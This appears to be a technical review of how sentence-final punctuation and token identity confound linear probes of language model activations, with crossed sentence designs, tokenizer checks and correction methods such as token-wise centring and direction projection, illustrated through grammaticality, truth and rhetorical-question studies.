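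Adding "yesterday" to the end of "I know what she ate." and "I know that she ate it." separates evidence of the gap from the period. In the first sentence, the gap is now evident at "yesterday", an ordinary word that comes before the period. The addition also gives both sentences the same last word. The added phrase should not look like an object. "This morning" is a worse choice than "yesterday" because the model may predict a food after "ate this".

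This design is older than current language models. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) tested recurrent networks with the sentence "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", in which "at sunrise" separates the gap after "devoured" from the end of the sentence. Research on human reading has a similar reason to avoid sentence ends. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues write in *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) that researchers often discard reading times for the last word of a sentence or clause because "wrap-up effects" distort them.

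The final period can still hold a summary of the whole sentence, but researchers can now look for the gap before the sentence ends.

### A crossed set of four sentences

Crossed materials allow researchers to keep real question marks. The following set combines a gap or no gap with a question or a statement:

| | Question | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | "Do you know what she ate yesterday?" (7 words) | "I know what she ate yesterday." (6 words) |
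| No gap | "Do you know that she ate it yesterday?" (8 words) | "I know that she ate it yesterday." (7 words) |

A baseline classifier given only the end mark is 50% accurate on this set, because each mark occurs equally often in sentences with and without a gap.

The vectors at the four end marks can be written as

$$h_{x,y} = m + x\,g + y\,s + xy\,c,$$

where $x$ is $+1$ with a gap and $-1$ without one, and $y$ is $+1$ for a question and $-1$ for a statement. The vector $m$ is the average of all four, $g$ is the effect of the gap, and $s$ is the effect of sentence type, including the mark. The vector $c$ captures any difference between the gap's effect in questions and its effect in statements. Subtracting one sentence's vector from another gives:

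| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Gap minus no gap, both questions | $2g + 2c$ |
| Gap minus no gap, both statements | $2g - 2c$ |
| Question minus statement, both with a gap | $2s + 2c$ |
| Question minus statement, both without a gap | $2s - 2c$ |
| Question with a gap minus statement without one | $2g + 2s$ |

The last row shows the confounded comparison, which mixes the gap with the sentence type. A mass-mean probe trained on all four sentences has the direction $(m+g)-(m-g) = 2g$, so neither the mark nor $c$ contributes to it.

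Researchers can also train a probe on the statements and test it on the questions. If the probe still ranks sentences with a gap above those without one, it has learned something that the two sentence types share. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy because changing the punctuation mark may shift all the scores.

The vector $g$ still includes everything that differs between the two rows of the set, including the complementizer (the word that introduces the embedded clause, "what" or "that") and the extra word "it". A classifier given only the number of words would correctly label every six-word and eight-word sentence and half of the seven-word ones, for an accuracy of 75%. A model encodes token positions, so a probe might also use sentence length.

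It is hard to match sentence pairs on everything except the property studied. The 2018 study compared its lion sentence with "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise", which has the same length but is ungrammatical, so the gap is confounded with grammaticality. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) cites a pair in which "I know that the lion attacked the gazelle in the desert" is grammatical but two words longer than its counterpart with "what". Verbs with an optional object avoid both problems. "I know that she ate yesterday." is grammatical and has as many words as "I know what she ate yesterday.", so a classifier based on length falls to 50%. However, this limits the pairs to verbs like "eat" and "read", and it slightly changes the meaning, since the sentence no longer refers to a particular food.

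The complementizer is harder to match, because "what" creates the gap in these sentences. One of the pairs used by Boguraev and colleagues contrasts "It was the boy that the man liked" with "It was clear that the man liked", which still needs an object. Both contain "that", but only the first has a gap. A probe that works on both these pairs and the "know" sentences cannot depend on "what" alone. The sentence "I know whether she ate it yesterday." contains an embedded question without a gap, so it can show whether a probe responds to embedded questions in general.

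The crossed set also pairs every question mark with "Do you", so its comparisons between questions and statements combine the effects of word order, subject and punctuation. To isolate the effect of punctuation, researchers can compare "You know what she ate yesterday?" with "You know what she ate yesterday." The words are identical, and English speakers do ask questions in this form. In a causal model, all the vectors before the final mark are identical too, so any difference at the last token results from the mark, including its effect on how the model interprets the sentence.

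The same approach works for harmful prompts. Researchers could write every request, harmful or harmless, both as an instruction ending in a period and as a question, for example "Write a tutorial on how to bake bread." and "How do I bake bread?" Truth is harder to cross with question marks because questions are neither true nor false, but researchers can cross it with other confounds, such as negation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, cites a 2024 finding that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements separates the two. The added statements seem to remain fairly natural. Haller and colleagues found that negated statements were no less predictable for the model than the originals, and that a nonlinear probe separated true from false statements equally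 well in both sets.

*CausalFlip* (2026) is a benchmark for judgements about cause and effect. Its designers found that language models could exploit patterns in how the questions were phrased, so they added a second, declarative phrasing and balanced the four combinations of phrasing and causal structure. They did this to stop models from using the phrasing to answer, but the balance would also prevent a probe from using the phrasing to predict the structure.

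### Checking the tokens

Two end marks that look the same can be different tokens. Most tokenizers split text into chunks with a fixed rule, then build tokens inside each chunk. As *TokEval* (2026) explains, a token cannot cross a chunk boundary, so the rule determines which characters can merge.

Some rules put every punctuation character in its own chunk. The rule for GPT-4o, which *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes, instead keeps a run of punctuation together with any line breaks after it. The rule in *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a newer language model, does the same and also allows a space before the punctuation. Under such rules, a period followed by a quotation mark or a newline can be a single token, different from a plain period, depending on the vocabulary.

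A tokenizer that merges punctuation with the next character can bring back a confound that the researchers thought they had removed. Suppose they put a newline after every sentence. If the vocabulary has a token for a period plus newline but none for a question mark plus newline, statements end in one token and questions in two. A script that reads the second-to-last token would then return the question mark for questions but the final word, such as "yesterday", for statements. Quotations cause a similar problem if one class contains more reported speech.

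The *Motif 3* rule puts the first period in the abbreviation "U.S." in the same chunk as the "S" and leaves the last period on its own. A study that compares sentence-final periods with other periods should therefore confirm that both are the same token.

Newer tokenizers may also merge whole words. *Motif 3* uses a second training stage in which a chunk can span several words, though it treats punctuation the same way as before. A sequence such as "what she" could then become one token, so the wh-word would have no vector of its own.

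To catch these problems, researchers should tokenize each text exactly as the model will receive it, with any template included, and then:

- print the last few token numbers and confirm that each end mark always has the same one
- confirm that the script reads the intended token in every class
- count the tokens in each version, since sentences with equal numbers of words can differ in tokens
- check that the special token at the start of the text is present in all inputs or in none

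Desai and Nair verified that each word in their materials was a single token. Boguraev and Mahowald instead intervened on the last token of a phrase when the phrase differed in length between two sentences. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) avoids differences in word pieces by changing the context and comparing the model's probabilities only at the critical region. Representations can be compared in the same way if the token is identical in both versions.

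### Templates and natural sentences

Crossed sets are easiest to produce from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. Templates let researchers generate thousands of pairs while controlling every token, but the results may apply only to those frames.

Amini and colleagues argued in 2022 that templates do not reflect the diversity of real language and therefore give biased estimates of how a property affects representations. They instead altered real sentences, for example to test gender probes, using an analysis of which words depend on which. The effects they estimated this way were stable across collections of text.

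This works well for gender because the changes are small and predictable. Adding a gap to a natural sentence is much harder because it requires inserting a wh-word, removing an object and making sure the main verb still fits. Boguraev and colleagues say they would like to use natural sentences, but find it difficult because their method needs matched pairs. For similar reasons, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* used fixed templates to edit words in period vectors. Some constructions also have no close minimal pair, according to the 2023 paper on construction grammar. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) compromises by building minimal pairs in many languages from parsed sentences.

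*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that poorly matched sentence pairs can make a model's grammar look worse than it is, because a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning. In a probing study, poor matching can instead make the model's grammar look better than it is, because the probe can use any additional difference between the classes as a cue.

Two recent studies test whether probes transfer from one kind of sentence to another. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on synthetic sentence pairs and tested them on three collections with human judgements of grammaticality. The probes did better than a method based on sentence probability, so artificial training sentences did not prevent them from generalising. Li and Kim trained probes on varied examples from linguistics papers and a textbook,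 then tested them on BLiMP's 67 template-based datasets. The probes' success rate ranged from 13.4% of datasets in the smallest model to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

Neither study trained the same probe on templated and natural versions of one contrast, so how much is lost by using templates is unknown. For now, a sensible compromise is to train on crossed templates and test on natural sentences. Researchers can draw the test sentences from a large collection of text, choosing equal numbers with and without a gap for each end mark and keeping their lengths similar. A probe that relied on a quirk of the templates would probably fail on these sentences, and one that relied on the end mark would score 50%.

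## Choosing which token to read and correcting for its identity

Researchers often have to use sentences they did not write and cannot rebalance. They can still choose which token to read and correct the vectors or the probe afterwards.

### What a constant period controls

The main advantage of reading the end mark instead of a word is that every sentence can end with the same mark. This keeps the vectors from clustering by word, as they did for "China" when Marks and Tegmark read the last word instead of the period. The clusters appeared in plots of the directions in which the vectors vary most, so they do not show that a trained probe would have failed.

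Reading from a constant period also brings in boundary and summary information, which can contain its own confounds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements that all end in a period. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." were almost perfect on new statements of this kind from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia.", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce both results.

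The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation was explained by two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained a share of about 0.38 and the other about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the direction unaffected by negation explained more. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same period in the same sentences if they read different layers.

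Negated statements also help separate truth from probability. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between the truth of city statements and the log probability the model assigns them was 0.85, but -0.63 for the negated versions. They trained some probes on both sets together so that probability could not serve as a consistent cue.

### Grammaticality at three places in a sentence

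Li and Kim compared the end mark with earlier words in their study of grammaticality. Their 25 models range from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and they read the final layer at three places:

- The critical region is where the ungrammatical sentence can no longer continue grammatically, as at "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump." If it contained several tokens, they averaged the vectors.
- The pre-critical region is the token just before it. Neither sentence contains an error yet, so a probe should fail here.
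- The final region is the end mark.

They used the 40 datasets in *BLiMP* (2019) that annotate the critical region. They trained a mass-mean probe on each dataset and tested it on held-out sentences from that dataset and on the other 39, which gives 1,600 combinations per model and region. Each probe used 1,600 sentences, and they repeated this 100 times with different samples. A combination counted as a success if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. They chose five points because probes in the pre-critical region differed from the shuffled ones by no more than about 2.6 points in either direction.

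Before training the probe, Li and Kim subtracted from each vector the mean of all vectors read at the same token, a step called token-wise centring. This prevents the probe from succeeding merely because one class has more question marks than the other.

All 25 models were sensitive to grammaticality at the critical and final regions, and none were at the pre-critical region. More combinations succeeded at the end mark, but successful probes at the critical region were more accurate on average. The success rate at the end mark ranged from 7.81% in the smallest model to 94.38% in Llama-3.1-8B.

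This is probably because the vector at the critical word depends more on the kind of error. Probes at the critical word were on average 14% more accurate when the training and test sentences contained the same kind of error, compared with 6.6% at the end mark. The critical word is therefore better for studying a particular error, while the end mark is better for finding a general distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

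Researchers who compare probabilities instead of vectors have faced the same choice. The *BLiMP* paper compared the probability of whole sentences with the probability of the critical word. The two methods mostly gave similar results, but Transformer-XL did much worse on grammatical agreement when the whole sentence was measured, apparently because the probabilities of irrelevant later words outweighed the difference at the critical word. GPT-2, however, did better on pronouns like "himself" when the whole sentence was measured. Later words can therefore add useful information or obscure it, and the same presumably applies to a summary at the end mark.

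The end mark is unlikely to explain Li and Kim's results, because the two sentences in a *BLiMP* pair usually have the same one. In one of the 40 datasets, however, the question mark predicts grammaticality perfectly, because the dataset tests words like "ever", which are acceptable in "Should she ever leave?" but not in "She should ever leave." That dataset appears in only 79 of the 1,600 combinations, too few to explain the larger models' high success rates.

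### Testing for probability and plausibility

Once the end mark is controlled, the main remaining confounds come from the summary of the sentence, including how probable the sentence is. Li and Kim therefore trained probes on data that reversed the usual link between grammaticality and probability. They took grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, then tested the probes on a different dataset. The largest drop in a model's mean accuracy was 3.19 points, and some models improved. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded before still did.

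Li and Kim expected a probe that relied on probability to fall to chance in this test. Such a probe should fall below chance, as in the examples with mismatched sentences, because the training data reverse the usual correlation. The small drop is therefore stronger evidence than they suggest that the probe does not rely on probability. However, a probe could still pass the test by detecting a trace of one very surprising word, since a sentence can contain such a word and still be fairly probable as a whole.

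They checked the effect of plausibility with another collection, SCaMP, which has plausible and implausible versions of the same datasets. In the implausible versions, even the grammatical sentences combine verbs with unsuitable nouns. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points on average when tested on implausible ones, and 90.2% of the successful combinations remained successful. A probe that detected any kind of strangeness should have done much worse.

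The accuracies were modest. For English, they averaged 66.6% in the five models with the strongest results. Li and Kim used a very simple probe and did not search for the best layer, so the vectors may contain more information than these accuracies show.

### The last token or an average of many

Pooling combines the vectors of many tokens into one, often by averaging them. This reduces the influence of the last token's identity. In an average over $T$ tokens, the end mark's own vector has a weight of $1/T$. The average can have other problems, such as distortion from the very large values that some models produce at the start of a text.

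Evidence is mixed on whether reading the last token or pooling across tokens works better. The comparisons by Sadeghi and Becker favored the last token. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 methods on 17 concepts in three models and found a small advantage for pooling. Reading the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.7640, while the best method, which combines windows of tokens, reached 0.7799. On six concepts of medium difficulty, including toxicity and sentiment, the difference grew to between 0.042 and 0.113. The last token's mean also varied more between models, by 0.026 compared with 0.008 for the best method.

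Neither study compares pooling specifically with reading an end mark, and neither describes a control for the end mark. Agarwal cut most passages to between 300 and 500 tokens, so the last token could be in the middle of a sentence. Sadeghi and Becker's longer reviews have the same problem, and their truthfulness texts end with the last token of an answer, whatever that token is. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the last token with an average over 128 tokens of the model's own output, where the last token is the one at which generation stopped.

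The distance between the relevant word and the last token may matter more than the choice between reading the last token and reading an average over tokens. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) used the last token of a prompt to predict human ratings of a noun's concreteness. The predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.98 when the noun came last and about 0.80 when other words followed it.

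### Rhetorical questions and the end of a paragraph

A probe described as reading the "last token" can also be reading different punctuation in each class, even when both classes consist of questions. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from questions that seek information. They read the last token of the whole input, which is not necessarily the end of the question and so may not be a question mark.

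One of its datasets contains 4,997 questions from Twitter. Each input joins a question to the tweet before it, so the input probably ends where the question does. The other dataset contains 971 questions from Reddit, and each input is the entire paragraph around the question. Of the six paragraphs that Yao and colleagues print as examples, four end in a period and two in an emoticon.

The end mark could easily be a confound in the Reddit data. Someone who asks a rhetorical question often goes on to make an argument, while someone who wants an answer may stop after the question. If so, more of the information-seeking paragraphs would end in a question mark. Yao and colleagues don't describe a control for this or a punctuation baseline, although counting the end marks in each class would take only a few minutes.

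Their other results suggest that punctuation is at most part of the explanation. Trained linear probes had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other still had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. A probe that had learned only the end punctuation of Reddit paragraphs should score close to 0.5 on Twitter if both classes there end the same way.

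They also added a direction learned from the Twitter data to a model's vectors while it wrote follow-up questions. When they added it strongly enough at certain layers, GPT-5.1 rated the questions at about 7 on a scale from 1 (informational) to 10 (rhetorical). A direction that encoded only the end mark would probably not have this effect.

The probes from the two datasets nevertheless differed in which questions they ranked as most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues compared the top fifth of each ranking and found that the number of questions in both groups, divided by the number in either, was often below 0.2. They conclude that the probes detect different kinds of rhetoric, one spread over a long argument and the other local to a short question. Differences in how the inputs end could also contribute to the low overlap.

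On the Reddit data, averaging over only the question's tokens was generally less stable than reading the last token, and often worse. This average excludes both the paragraph's final punctuation mark and all the other text after the question, so either omission could explain the worse results.

### Reading an earlier token

In a causal model, activations at a token don't depend on later tokens, so researchers can avoid the effect of a sentence's end mark by reading a token before it. The end marks of earlier sentences can still affect those activations. An earlier token is most useful when it is the same in both classes, because otherwise its identity can become the confound.

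In a bidirectional model, reading an earlier token does not avoid the confound from the end mark, because every token can receive information from that mark. This includes the special token at the start of the text, which Yao and colleagues used in a comparison with the bidirectional model ModernBERT. Researchers using such a model have to remove the end mark, or make it the same in every sentence, before they run the model.

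Removing the mark may also change how a model treats the sentence boundary. Earlier research cited by Liu and Ding (2025) in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers* found that people read the last word of a sentence more slowly than other words, but that the slowdown shrinks when the period is missing. Liu and Ding found a loosely similar effect in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 when they measured how much a model's prediction of the next word changes if it can use only the last few words instead of the full 100-word context.

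The change became much smaller once those few words reached back past the start of the current sentence. This boundary effect nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark in the input. It weakened but remained when they made the text meaningless by replacing nouns and verbs at random. At least in these models, much of the boundary effect depends on the mark itself, so deleting a period does more than shorten the input by one token.

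### Measuring how much the mark gives away

Researchers who read the end mark should first measure how well it predicts the label. A punctuation-only baseline does this by assigning to each mark the label that it has most often. Its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \max(n_{m,0},\, n_{m,1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences and $n_{m,0}$ and $n_{m,1}$ are the numbers of negative and positive sentences that end in mark $m$. For example, suppose there are 100 sentences in each class, with 90% of the positives ending in a question mark and 90% of the negatives in a period. The baseline is then 90% accurate.

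A probe can beat the baseline and still do no better than guessing on the sentences where the mark gives the wrong answer. For example, a probe with an accuracy of 95% could classify all 180 typical sentences correctly but only 10 of the 20 exceptions. Researchers should therefore report the results separately for each mark. AUROC is a good measure here because giving every sentence with a question mark the same high score does not raise it, even though most of those sentences are positive.

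A stricter test is to train on one mark and test on the other, as with crossed materials. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the first entry of each vector encodes the property ($\pm 1$) and the second encodes the mark ($\pm 3$). If all training sentences end in a period, the class means are $(1, -3)$ and $(-1, -3)$, so the mass-mean direction is $(2, 0)$, which also works for question marks. But with the 90/10 split, only 10 positive sentences end in a period, which is very few for estimating a direction with thousands of entries. Failure is also harder to interpret than success, because the model might represent the property in both kinds of sentence but along different directions.

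### Token-wise centring

Token-wise centring keeps all the data and removes the average effect of each mark. For sentence $i$ with end mark $m_i$, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{m_i},$$

where $\bar{h}_{m_i}$ is the mean of all vectors read at that mark. This is different from subtracting a single mean from the whole dataset, which Marks and Tegmark and Poulis and colleagues did. A single mean moves all the vectors by the same amount, so the difference between question marks and periods remains. If every sentence ends in a period, the two methods are the same.

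In the 90/10 example, the mean of the vectors at question marks is

$$0.9\,(1, 3) + 0.1\,(-1, 3) = (0.8, 3),$$

and the mean at periods is $(-0.8, -3)$. After centring, positive sentences become $(0.2, 0)$ if they end in a question mark and $(1.8, 0)$ if they end in a period. Their class mean is

$$0.9\,(0.2, 0) + 0.1\,(1.8, 0) = (0.36, 0).$$

The mean of the negatives is $(-0.36, 0)$, so the probe's direction is $(0.72, 0)$. This direction depends only on the property, whereas the direction without centring was $(2, 4.8)$.

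In general, if a share $p$ of each class follows the pattern, the direction after centring is $(8p(1-p),\ 0)$:

| Share following the pattern | Direction without centring | Direction after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 75% | (2, 3) | (1.5, 0) |
| 90% | (2, 4.8) | (0.72, 0) |
| 99% | (2, 5.88) | (0.08, 0) |
| 100% | (2, 6) | (0, 0) |

When the property and the punctuation mark are perfectly confounded, centring removes information about both. Every positive sentence has the vector $(1, 3)$, which is also the mean at question marks, so subtracting the mean leaves zero, and the same happens to the negatives. A probe can then only guess, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the property. Li and Kim's dataset for "ever" would have this problem if they computed the means within that dataset alone.

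When the data are noisy, a nearly perfect confound is almost as bad as a perfect one. With 100 sentences in each class and a standard deviation of 1 in each entry, noise alone would typically change an entry of the direction by about $\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.14$. At 99%, the remaining 0.08 would be too small to distinguish from this noise.

Even when punctuation predicts the label 90% of the time, centring can make a good probe look poor. Most sentences with a question mark are positive, so the mean at question marks is close to the positive class. Subtracting that mean leaves typical sentences only 0.2 from the probe's threshold and the exceptions 1.8 away. With a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry, accuracy is about 62%, compared with 90% for the punctuation-only baseline. But the AUROC for sentences with the same mark is about 0.92, so the probe separates the classes well and only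 its threshold is wrong.

Researchers can fix this by subtracting the midpoint between the two class means at each mark, computed from the training data, instead of the mean of all vectors there. At question marks, the midpoint of $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$ is $(0, 3)$. The direction is then $(2, 0)$, and accuracy rises to about 84%. The method still needs enough sentences of both classes at every mark.

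Centring works better for punctuation than for words because each punctuation mark occurs many times. If a word occurs only once in the data, its vector is the same as its mean, and subtracting that mean leaves zero. This could affect rare words in the critical region.

Centring has no effect on a confound that varies among sentences with the same mark. If statements about cities all end in a period, centring subtracts the same mean from every vector, and the probe can still use negation or probability. Centring also cannot remove a difference in how the model represents the property at question marks and at periods.

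### Adjusting for variation within each class

Another correction gives less weight to vector entries that vary a lot within a class. The mass-mean probe can do this by replacing the direction $\theta$ with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their class means. Marks and Tegmark recommend this version when the test data resemble the training data. $\Sigma$ has no inverse when the vectors have thousands of entries and there are fewer sentences than entries, so Sadeghi and Becker use $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta$, which approaches the ordinary mass-mean direction as $\lambda$ grows.

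In the 90/10 example, the second entry varies within each class because of the exceptions, with a variance of 3.24. Suppose that noise adds 0.25 to the variance of both entries. The adjusted direction, with $\lambda = 0$, is

$$\left(\frac{2}{0.25},\ \frac{4.8}{3.49}\right) \approx (8,\ 1.4).$$

A positive sentence that ends in a period now scores about $8 - 4.1 = 3.9$ on average, instead of -12.4, so the probe usually classifies it correctly. Like centring, the adjustment depends on the exceptions. Without them, the confounding is perfect, both entries have the same variance within each class, and the direction is again a multiple of $(2, 6)$.

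### Removing a punctuation direction

Researchers can also estimate a direction $u$ that separates the marks and delete each vector's component along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h^{\top}u}{u^{\top}u}\,u.$$

The result depends on which sentences they use to estimate $u$. If they use the perfectly confounded data, $u$ is $(2, 6)$ and the projection reduces every vector to zero, as centring does. If they use pairs with identical words, such as "You know what she ate yesterday?" and the same sentence with a period, $u$ is $(0, 6)$. Projecting it out leaves $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the property remains even when the main dataset is perfectly confounded.

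This advantage over centring holds only if the direction is the same in both sets of sentences. Real models may also use more than one direction for punctuation. For example, one of the sentence-end features in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* responds especially to periods before transitions such as "In addition". To delete several directions, researchers can put them into a matrix $U$ with perpendicular columns of length one and compute $h' = h - UU^{\top}h$. Deleting more directions increases the risk of deleting part of the property.

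Li and Kim used this method to test whether their grammaticality probes detected general acceptability. They computed directions for 26 datasets on truth, plausibility, imageability and similar properties. Probes trained on these datasets succeeded on 11.5% of the grammaticality datasets, compared with 55.9% for probes trained on other grammaticality datasets, so there was some overlap. The grammaticality probes worked almost as well after they removed either the average of the 26 directions or the one most similar to the grammaticality direction.

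They removed the direction from the probe rather than from the vectors, but for a mass-mean probe the two operations give the same scores. As a control, they projected out the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes. The original probes could then no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which confirmed that the method can remove a signal.

Researchers studying punctuation should run a similar check by training a new probe, after the projection, to tell question marks from periods. If the probe succeeds, $u$ did not capture the whole difference. Even if a linear probe fails, a nonlinear one may succeed. Because earlier layers have already used the mark to process the sentence, removing its direction later does not undo those effects.

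### When the mark made little difference

Poulis and colleagues directly tested whether a truth direction depends on the identity of the last token. They compared plain statements, which end in a period, with prompts that ask "Is the following correct?", give the statement and end in "Answer:". The truth directions from the two formats were quite different, and almost perpendicular for simple factual statements. The difference in the last token could have been the cause.

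To check, they trained probes on two more versions of the prompt:

| Version | End of the prompt | Truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Colon replaced | "... is in France. Answer." | very similar to the version with "Answer:" |
| Suffix dropped | "... is in France." | very similar to plain statements |

The punctuation mark's identity was a minor factor in this case. Replacing the colon with a period barely changed the directions, especially in the later layers, where truth becomes easier to detect. Removing "Answer" brought the directions close to those for plain statements, even though the question about correctness remained.

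The suffix both signals that an answer comes next and moves the reading position to a token after the statement. Two further prompts, both ending in "Answer:", show that the question also has some influence. One starts with the meaningless line "Green table running bright." and the other with an instruction to read the sentence. Their truth directions also differed from those for plain statements, but less than when the prompt asked about correctness.

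Within each version, true and false statements end in the same token. That token adds roughly the same vector to both classes, and the vector cancels in the difference between them. In the two-coordinate example, changing the second entry from 3 to -3 in every sentence leaves the direction at $(2, 0)$. The experiment therefore shows that the model represents truth in much the same way at a colon and at a period, but not that a probe would ignore the punctuation mark if true statements ended in a colon and false ones in a period.

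*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small effect in probes trained to detect whether two words rhyme. The words had a slash, a comma, a period or nothing between them. In GPT-2, accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points among the three marks at every depth tested. In the last layer, it was about 77% with any of the marks and 61.6% without one, so the presence of a separator mattered far more than the choice of mark.
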